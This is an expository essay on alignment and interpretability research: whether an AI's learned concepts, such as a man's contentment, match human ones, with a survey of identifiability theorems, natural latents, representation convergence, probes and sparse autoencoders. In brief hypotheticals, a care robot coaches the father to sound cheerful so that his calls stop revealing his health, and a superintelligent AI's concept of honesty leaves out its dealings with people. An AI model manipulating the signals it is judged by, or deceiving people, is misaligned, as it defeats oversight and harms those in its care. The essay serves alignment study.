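Even where one of these theorems applies in full, it yields a list of unnamed variables, some of which may have their signs reversed. Someone still has to work out, for example, that the third variable is contentment and that higher values mean less of it. The theorems also assume that the data came from latent variables like the ones they recover. If Demski's psychologists are right about depression, there is no latent depression variable for any method to recover.

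### Next-token predictors

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For them the ambiguity is much smaller, at least at the last step of the computation. Such a model turns the text so far, x, into a list of M numbers f(x), and it has another list of M numbers g(y) for every possible next token y. It then gives token y the probability

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)·g(y′)).

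Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two models of this form make identical predictions, then their lists f(x) and f′(x) differ only by a linear map. The proof is short. Take two tokens, a and b, and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms gives

(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x)

for every text x. Each pair of tokens gives one such equation. With M pairs whose differences point in independent directions, the equations can be solved for f′(x), and the answer is f′(x) = A f(x) for a fixed invertible matrix A that is the same for every text.

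The requirement of M independent differences is called the diversity condition. It is easy to meet if there are many more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions.

Predictions alone can't reduce the ambiguity any further. Multiplying every f(x) by any invertible matrix, such as the 45-degree rotation, leaves the predictions unchanged if the token lists are adjusted to compensate.

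#### What a linear ambiguity costs

If contentment is a weighted sum of the numbers in one model, it is also a weighted sum in every model that makes the same predictions. The weights differ, but the sum comes out the same, so a linear ambiguity preserves a concept like this. However, no single number has to stand for anything, so a designer can't expect to find contentment by checking the numbers one at a time, and needs labelled examples to work out the weights. With a thousand dimensions and no other information, that takes roughly a thousand correctly labelled texts, and the designer has to work out new weights after every retraining.

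Similarity between texts isn't reliable either, because the matrix A can stretch some directions and shrink others. Two texts that are close together in one model may be far apart in another, even if the models make identical predictions. A pointer defined as "whatever is most similar to these examples" could therefore pick out different things in the two models.

Changing the concept is also harder than reading it. In the rotated model, adding 1.41 to w₁ raises both contentment and drowsiness by 1. To raise contentment alone by 1, the designer has to add 0.71 to w₁ and subtract 0.71 from w₂. The designer can't tell from examples labelled only for contentment which change is right, because both have the same effect on contentment. The designer therefore also has to find drowsiness and anything else that should not change.

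#### Which properties every equivalent model shares

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to cases where the diversity condition fails or the two models use lists of different lengths. Any parts of f(x) at right angles to everything in the token lists have no effect on predictions, so they can be distorted in any way. Only the parts that affect predictions have to match between the two models, up to a linear map.

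Marconato and colleagues then asked which linear patterns must appear either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. Their example is the question "Is the text written in English?" Suppose a linear classifier can use one model's f(x) to predict how that model would answer if the question followed the text. The same is then true of every model with the same predictions, under certain conditions, mainly that the pattern lies in the parts of f(x) that affect predictions.

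This is useful to the daughter, but limited. If a linear classifier can read one model's answer to "Is he content?" from its summary of the day's notes, a linear classifier can do the same for every equivalent model. But it reads only the model's answer, which may be the one people would expect rather than the true one.

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee for other patterns. In language models, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is often parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". The theorem guarantees this only within the parts that affect predictions, but researchers keep seeing it in plots of the whole lists. Marconato and colleagues suggest that something beyond the predictions, perhaps the training algorithm or the network's design, leads models to a tidier subset of the possible solutions. If so, real models may be more alike than the theorems require, but nobody can rely on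 that without knowing the cause.

#### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and nearly equal predictions do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close while their representations remain far from any linear relation. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

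They start with a model that sorts inputs into clusters, one for each label, and they make a second model by shuffling the clusters. When the models are unsure of their answers, the shuffle changes their outputs, because a cluster's neighbours get some of the probability. As the models become more confident, almost all the probability goes to the top label, so which wrong labels are nearby hardly affects the outputs. In one series of examples, the divergence between the two models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between their representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

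Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained the same image classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, the other between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the matched correlation was only 0.55, which shows that equal performance isn't enough to make two networks' representations match. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks' predictions were not close, with a divergence of about 1.1. The networks also had to represent everything in two dimensions, which leaves little room for a natural arrangement.

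A more hopeful result comes from Nielsen and colleagues, who defined a stricter distance between predictions that also accounts for the relative probabilities of unlikely labels. If two models are within ε of each other by this measure, their representations differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions and a difference of 1 means the representations are unrelated. With two dimensions, this bound is informative only when ε is below 0.25, and with a thousand dimensions, only when ε is below 0.0005. In tests on a small artificial task, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. Larger models may therefore agree more than the worst case allows, though a toy task with at most 18 labels is weak evidence about large language models.

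### Behaviour and simplicity don't reveal what people want

A designer might try to avoid all this by having the robot learn the goal from the daughter's behaviour, but this runs into the ambiguity in human choices that Demski lists under identifiability. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain how this ambiguity arises. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R), which is what the person does in each situation.

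The daughter phones her father every Sunday. She may want him to be well and act sensibly on that. She may want him to be miserable and always do the opposite of what would achieve her aims. Or she may want nothing and phone out of habit. All three explanations fit everything she does. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because there is always some planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. A change in the planner can hide a change in her wants, just as a change in the decoder hid the change in the latent variables in the rotation example.

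Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so watching her for longer can't help. Without further assumptions, whatever a helper does, there is some reward function for which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, and the paper's main argument shows why. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits her behaviour can be run to produce that behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Three silly explanations come very close to this limit:

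- She wants nothing, and her planner is just a list of what she does.
- She gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, and she takes whatever reward is nearest.
- She gets a penalty for doing exactly what she does, and she seeks out penalties.

A reasonable account of her is longer, since it also has to capture which of her choices were mistakes. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward function and the planner in any such account gives another of almost the same length, in which she wants the opposite. The argument isn't fully formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest. But choosing that language would require already knowing the right answer.

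If a daughter unfailingly does what is good for her father, it seems wrong to say that she wants him to be miserable in any ordinary sense of "wants". But that judgement relies on a view about how wants and actions normally go together, which can't be inferred from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call such views normative assumptions. They argue that people must share many of them, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Asking the daughter what she wants is sensible, but it also relies on a normative assumption. Her answer is more behaviour, and it helps only if the robot's designers assume that she usually means what she says.

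## When two world models must share a concept

A woman and her father's care robot might predict his phone calls equally well but explain them with different latent variables, as the rotation example showed. But some latent variables must carry over from one model to the other, however strange the other is. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out which ones in *Natural Latents*.

### Mediation and redundancy

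Suppose the father is either well or ill for a whole month, and his daughter phones him every day. Let X₁ be the record of the first fifteen calls and X₂ the record of the last fifteen. She and the robot agree on the probability of every possible pair of records. She explains the records with a latent variable Λ_A, which is his health, and the robot explains them with its own latent variable Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the two agents agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, but the agents can disagree about anything else in the world.

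Each agent's latent variable also has to account for whatever connects the two records. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Gloomy calls early in the month make gloomy calls later more likely, but only because both are signs of illness. Someone who already knew he was ill would learn nothing about the later calls from the earlier ones, so his health mediates between them.

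The second condition is redundancy. A latent variable Λ′ is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant over small patches of a photograph of the bicycle, because you can tell the colour from any one patch.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions. Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. The complete record X₁ is a mediator, but it isn't redundant because the later calls don't determine it. A constant is trivially redundant, but it doesn't mediate.

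### Why the other model can't leave it out

The main theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

To see why, fix one value λ of the mediator. Given λ, the two records are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′. Let p be the probability, given λ, that Λ′ has a particular value v. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) both equal v with probability p, because they are always equal, and with probability p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Each value of the mediator therefore determines the value of Λ′.

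If the daughter's latent variable is natural, it is redundant. The robot's latent variable is a mediator by assumption, so it determines hers, which allows translation between the agents. This holds whether the robot's model is expressed in terms of illnesses, molecules or thousands of unlabelled numbers.

Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. The robot could use the record X₁ itself as its latent variable. This would be an odd explanation of the calls, but it meets the mediation condition, because someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. If the daughter's latent variable has to be a function of anything the robot might use, it has to be a function of X₁. The robot could also use X₂, so the daughter's variable has to be a function of X₂ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

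If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two contain the same information. They may still express it differently. Suppose the natural latent in some set of data is the pair of contentment and drowsiness. The rotated pair w₁ and w₂ contains the same information, so the theorem treats the two pairs as equivalent and can't pick out contentment. The theorem also guarantees that some function translates one model into the other, but it doesn't provide that function.

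### A coin, a gas and a month of calls

Exact natural latents are rare, because they require two parts of the world to share some information exactly and to be otherwise unrelated. Most interesting cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far a variable is from being an exact natural latent, using entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy.

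In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent once she knows it. The median is nearly redundant, since both batches usually give the same one. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6 percent of the time, and then the second batch leaves her with roughly one bit of uncertainty about the first batch's median. Averaged over all biases, the exact calculation gives 0.058 bits of uncertainty.

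With approximate conditions, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where the left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known, and the two terms on the right are the errors in mediation and redundancy. For Carol's coin, ε_med is 0 and ε_red is 0.058, so the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so a more careful count of the errors halves this to 0.058. The same bound holds for any other mediator. Somebody who described the coin by its shape and distribution of weight, and never thought about bias, would still have a model that nearly determines the median.

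Temperature is the standard physical example. In a closed container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large portion gives almost the same temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so portions that aren't too close together should be roughly independent once the temperature is known. A model that tracked every molecule would therefore determine the temperature, even if none of its variables were labeled "temperature".

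The father's health can also qualify. With the probabilities from the first example of his phone calls, applied to whole months instead of days, the uncertainty about his health is 0.47 bits before any calls. A single call reduces this only to 0.34 bits, so his health is far from redundant over single calls. Fifteen calls reduce it to about 0.0073 bits. If the robot's latent variable accounts for everything that connects the two halves of the month, knowing that variable leaves at most about 0.015 bits of uncertainty about his health.

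A concept can pass these tests without naming a hidden cause. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, one feature of a system almost never changes over some period while chance scrambles the rest. That feature is then an approximate natural latent between the system's states at the start and end of the period. This may help with Demski's example of depression as a set of symptoms that keep each other going. If people stay in that state for months while the details vary from day to day, a model of all the links between symptoms could still determine whether somebody is depressed. The word "depression" would then refer to something, even though no single variable causes the symptoms.

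### What approximation does to the guarantee

The size of the errors depends on how the data is divided. Wentworth and Lorell's bound gets worse as the number of observables grows, so thirty separate calls would give a much weaker guarantee than two batches of fifteen. Grouping helps because each batch contains enough evidence to settle the question.

A small average error can also include rare, serious errors. With an uncertainty of 0.015 bits, the robot's variable could still be wrong about the father's health in roughly one month in 700. This hardly matters if the robot only watches, but a robot that chooses among many treatments may pick one for which the variable is wrong, as it did with the overrated drugs. The average also assumes that the calls follow the pattern both agents expected. If the robot starts coaching the father to sound cheerful, his calls stop revealing his health, and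 the theorem no longer applies.

Wentworth and Lorell also define a looser kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. Each part of the data has to be as informative about the latent variable as all the data together, but it doesn't have to determine the variable. This definition fits more real cases but gives a messier guarantee. They announced a proof that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too. According to an update in the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open.

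### Many concepts at once

A natural latent is a single package of information, but people have thousands of overlapping concepts. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with whole systems of latent variables. Demski's review of it, *Condensation* (2025), describes an information desk where visitors may ask several questions at a time. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions, and the notebooks should be organized so that the clerk fetches as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so putting that material in its own notebook with both tags keeps a visitor who asks about both subjects from getting it twice.

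In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the questions are variables whose values someone wants to know. A condensation is perfect if the clerk always fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same questions approximately correspond, so their users could translate between them.

Unlike natural latents, this can rule out the rotated variables. Suppose the father's appetite depends only on his contentment and his reaction time only on his drowsiness. Answering a question about his appetite takes one notebook with the original variables but both with w₁ and w₂, so the clerk fetches unneeded information about his drowsiness. If both states affect everything people might ask about, this advantage disappears.

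The theory is at an early stage. Some sets of questions have no condensation that is even approximately perfect, and the score doesn't count the effort of working out an answer from the notebooks. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat illustrates one strong form of the theory with biased dice, where each observation is a sum of rolls, and asks for less artificial examples. He also considers a picture of a tree, with one latent variable for its rough shape and others for its branches. The shape is hard to infer without seeing the branches, so the two kinds of variable aren't cleanly separate. In such cases the theory gives a looser match, in which a few variables in one model together determine each variable in the other. That might be good enough for the care robot, because a goal can depend on a function of four variables as easily as on one, as long as someone can find those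 variables.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

These theorems apply to any concept that meets their conditions, but they don't show that the concepts people use meet them. Wentworth, in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposes that most do. He treats an abstraction as a summary of the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. He argues that such summaries must often be small compared with a full description, because science could not otherwise work as it does. The hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds will arrive at approximately the same ones.

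Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect this. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system that has to predict one thing from another and can pass on only a little information. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it suits a system that must not depend on any single input.

They also point out that small children learn new words from a handful of examples. If every way of sorting a thousand objects into two groups were a possible meaning of "dog", a child would have to be told about all thousand objects. Children must therefore have a short list of candidate meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but much weaker evidence that machines share them, because people also have the same kind of brain.

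### Do neural networks converge?

Most of the direct evidence about machines comes from comparing trained networks. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main test used images with captions. For each image, they listed the other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many image-caption pairs appeared in both lists. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

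In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) repeated the test on 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. They found that model size alone can inflate scores that compare the whole pattern of similarities between samples. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper networks have more layers to compare, from which researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, measured how well the mismatched pairs scored, and counted only what exceeded that level.

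After the correction, the correlation between language ability and centred kernel alignment, a global similarity score, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Chance has little effect on neighbour overlap, because unrelated models would share only about 1 percent of each item's ten nearest neighbours in a test of this size. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart things are.

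Later papers disagree about where to draw this line. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest network of links that joins all the samples in each model. More capable models generally shared more of these links, even after Gröger's correction, which suggests agreement beyond immediate neighbours. The trend flattened when the links also had to match in length.

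However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that such a network always contains each sample's link to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, about 88 percent of the shared links were of this kind, so the result mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also question the correction, which turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85 on one family of language models. They attribute this reversal to picking the best-matching layers. When they compared layers at fixed positions instead, the trend kept its direction after the correction. They regard global convergence as an open question.

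*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap between vision and language models drops when the test uses more images. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop to a stricter test, since the ten nearest neighbours in a large collection are closer together than those in a small one. But overlap dropped much less for pairs of models that both handle images or both handle text. This suggests that vision and language models agree on broad groupings and disagree on finer ones. They may both put dogs with dogs without agreeing about which dogs are most alike. *Back into Plato's Cave* also finds that longer captions improve alignment only up to a point, and that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as their reasoning scores rise.

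Fine distinctions can matter most for a goal. Pictures of a contented man and of a sedated man who is smiling belong to the same broad group, but a robot that looks after someone has to tell the two states apart. None of these experiments tests whether networks share such distinctions, or checks for mediation and redundancy. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still don't agree on what the networks are converging to.

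The networks may also agree because people made all their training data, using human concepts to choose what to photograph and write about. Their agreement doesn't show that a mind that learned from other sources would arrive at the same concepts. A developer can fairly reply that, for a robot that learns mostly from human data, the cause doesn't matter as long as the robot ends up with the concept of a healthy father. But the shared concept then depends on how developers currently train AI. We would need separate evidence that a system has the concept if it learned mainly from simulations or its own experiments.

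### If the AI predicts better than people do

The theorems assume that the AI's predictions agree with people's, but a very capable AI's presumably would not. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a forum post, argues in a footnote that results like those on natural latents would not apply to a superintelligent system because its predictive model would be different and stronger.

The objection is right about the theorem as it stands, but the two models only need to agree about X₁ and X₂. The robot can know far more medicine than the daughter and still agree with her about how often her father will sound cheerful. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about scientific theories. If an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains everything that connects those parts, then the old theory's natural latents carry over to the new one.

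This doesn't help where the daughter's predictions are wrong. Perhaps men with early heart failure sound cheerful much more often than she thinks, and the robot knows it. She and the robot then disagree even about a record that lists each call only as cheerful or gloomy, and the theorem guarantees nothing about her concept of his health. The robot may still have a very similar concept, since her predictions are only somewhat wrong. But how similar it is depends on how much they disagree, and nobody knows how much a system far more capable than people would disagree with them.

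### Whether the things people value are natural

Temperature depends only on the gas, but concepts such as justice depend partly on human instincts and history, so another mind has less reason to form the same concepts. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the good has no simple natural abstraction, because most people who believe they have found one leave out much of what others value.

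The objection is strong against an AI that is supposed to discover goodness by itself, but weaker against the care robot. The father's health and mood could be natural even if the weight the daughter gives each is peculiar to her. She would then have to state the weights separately, but she could do so in terms the robot shares.

Some inputs are also hard to classify. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) asks whether an ant trap is dishonest. The trap deceives ants into carrying poison home as food, but most people wouldn't call it dishonest, perhaps because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. If a superintelligent AI didn't think of itself as communicating with people, it could have a perfectly good concept of honesty that didn't cover its dealings with them.

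The post criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for returning to the same few examples, such as gases, dogs, trees and biased coins, and very rarely discussing friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes test cases, starting with balls and oranges and ending with monogamy and consciousness, but leaves the mathematics for later posts.

Even the familiar examples need careful setup before the theorem applies. A single atom doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, so "dog" isn't redundant over atoms, and somebody has to choose larger pieces. The father's health qualified only because the example kept it fixed for a month and gave exact odds for how he sounds. His contentment may change within an hour, and with the same odds, a single call would leave most of the uncertainty about it.

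## Finding a concept inside a trained network

Even if a theorem guarantees that some function of the robot's internal numbers gives the father's contentment, designers still have to find that function. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To locate contentment, designers look for a pattern in these activations that tracks how content the father is and that the network uses.

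### From labelled examples to a candidate

The search usually starts with examples. The designers might collect 1,000 sets of daily notes about old men, half of them content, run the network on each set, and save the activations h from one layer. They then train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the activations. The simplest kind computes

P(content) = σ(w·h + b),

where training chooses the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and this direction is the candidate.

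A good score on new notes shows that the activations contain information that predicts the labels, but not that the information is about contentment. Suppose a smile and contentment go together in 95 percent of the notes. A probe that detects smiles will be right 95 percent of the time, while one that detects contentment with some noise might be right 92 percent of the time, so the wrong probe scores higher on ordinary notes. To tell the probes apart, the designers need notes about discontented men who smile because of a drug, and about content men whose faces are stiff from Parkinson's disease. On these cases the smile probe is always wrong and the contentment probe is still right 92 percent of the time. Someone has to think of such cases, but a few dozen of them can be more useful than thousands of ordinary ones.

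The network may also not use what the probe reads. A probe can often read several different descriptions of a situation off the same activations, and it can't show which one the network uses (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*). Probe results can also depend on how the labels describe the situation. In networks trained on the board game Othello, results differed depending on whether the labels described the board in the standard way or relative to the player whose turn it was.

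A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild the activations of the first from a long list of fixed directions, called features:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each d is a feature and each a is how active that feature is. For any one input, almost all the a's are zero. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most, then name the feature, for example "percent signs" or "adverbs of frequency". This can reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. But the autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activations from few features, so it may split the concept of contentment into several features. Other preferences for sparsity can do the same.

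### Changing the candidate

To find out whether the network uses a direction, designers change it and watch the output. Let h_A be the activations for notes about a content man and h_B the activations for notes about an unhappy one, and scale w to length 1. The designers replace h_A with

h_A + (w·h_B − w·h_A) w.

This gives the contented man's activations the unhappy man's value along w and leaves everything at right angles to w unchanged. The rest of the network then runs as usual. If w represents contentment, the network's forecasts of the man's sleep and appetite should become those for an unhappy man, and its forecast of his rent should stay the same. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, and they score a candidate direction by the share of swaps that have the expected effect on the output.

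In April 2026, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reported a causal result of this general kind, that the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 has representations of emotion concepts that influence its outputs. This gives some hope of finding a representation of contentment. But such a representation could track the mood a text conveys, which may differ from the mood of the person the text describes.

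A successful swap is better evidence than a high probe score because it shows that later layers respond to the direction. But it is evidence only about the outputs that the designers checked. Swapping a variable that represents smiles, rather than contentment, would also change the forecast of how cheerful the man sounds. The designers have to check a forecast that smiles and contentment would affect differently, such as whether he will ask to stop taking the drug.

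### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's force

All of this effort is wasted if the network has no such variable. Vafa and colleagues tested this possibility in a setting where they knew the right answer. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun, every week in half of the systems and every six months in the other half. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had never seen, where 1 is perfect.

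In Newton's account, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine how they move next. To test whether the network had learned to describe orbits this way, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets in which the output was a simple function of those quantities. They trained the network a little further on each one and looked at how it extended the pattern to new cases. It often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

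They also trained the network further to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 percent of the true forces, and the network's other predictions were poor. They then trained it on force strengths from 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all of them nonsensical, and three left out distance altogether. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

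The network had little need to represent force, because the simulated planets didn't pull on one another. Each orbit was a fixed ellipse, which Kepler's geometric rules are enough to predict. A planet's own mass also has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, although the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. The recorded positions may therefore have contained little information about mass, which is needed to calculate the force the network was tested on. This makes the result less surprising, but it is just as relevant to the care robot, which may have little need to represent how a man feels if it can predict his week from his routine.

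The experiment is weaker evidence about large language models, which are thousands of times bigger and learn from text that includes physics textbooks. It also tests how a network generalises after further training, so a probe might still have read the force from the activations. But generalisation is what matters to someone who wants to teach a goal from a limited number of examples. Vafa and colleagues note that another kind of network did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbits when its designers built his laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed.

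The Othello networks' top predicted moves were legal about 90 percent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had kept enough information about the board to predict which moves could come next, and they tended to represent positions with the same legal moves as if they were the same position. A robot trained to predict photographs might likewise fail to distinguish a sedated man from a content one if the two look alike in photographs.

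### When the search gives several answers

Even if the network has the right variable, different searches for it may return different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 features, and both saw the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting values. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of one with those of the other to make the pairs as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its partner pointed in nearly the same direction. The two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent.

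Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run still appeared in none of the others. Some unmatched features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in another run responded to small groups of letters inside longer words.

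The language model was the same in every run, so the differences came from the autoencoders. Longer training increased the overlap and larger autoencoders reduced it. An older design was more stable, and earlier researchers who used it with smaller autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that more than 90 percent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses. Designers who find a contentment feature should therefore check that it turns up in other runs. If they don't find one, they can't conclude that the network lacks the concept.

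Causal tests can also support more than one explanation of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. Another is to check for "the first without the second" or "the second without the first". Only the first method has a variable for "at least one is true", so whether the network contains that variable depends on which method it uses.

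The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to test every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links inputs to outputs. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and they could interpret each one, on average, as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. They also started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

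The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one. Training one network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. This gives some hope for language models, which learn a great many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

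Any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it may be enough for fixing a known bug. Using one to define a goal is riskier, because two explanations that match on every case the designers tried may give different predictions in the unusual situations a robot creates when it pursues a goal based on one of them.

#### How flexible the search may be

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, showed that interchange interventions prove nothing if the search is flexible enough. Researchers often apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activations, make the swap in the transformed numbers, and then reverse the map. In the formula above, the map is just a rotation that turns w into one of the axes. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, any network can be aligned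 perfectly with any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions.

One of the assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables from it, and put them where the researchers are looking. The map can do this even if the network has learned nothing. In one test, a language model had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues found maps that scored 100 percent on untrained models with random parameters.

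Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this, but it may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way, and evidence is growing that such concepts exist. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. They also found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests repeating any search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search finds "contentment" just as easily there, its result is not evidence that the network learned the concept in training.

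### Single neurons

Researchers add probes, autoencoders and alignment maps to a network. If the network's own parts had clear meanings, the choice of tool could affect the answer less. Neurons are the obvious parts to examine. A neuron in a language model computes one number, its activation, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

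Many researchers stopped studying neurons one at a time because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata had helped to find the original evidence for superposition and now thinks the field misread it. With positive and negative activations counted separately, about 90 percent of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job. Another 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. Many neurons that look muddled started with one idea and extended to related ones. One detected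 the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns against relying on the 90 percent figure, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what counts as one job.

Other findings point the same way:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the specialised parts of a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Written descriptions of neurons predicted whether they would fire on a passage with 95 percent accuracy, compared with random text. Some neurons did have several unrelated jobs.
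- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fires for both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, which sounds muddled until one sees that it adds "John" in both cases.
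- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a neuron-based account of a computation can be as sparse as one based on autoencoder features.

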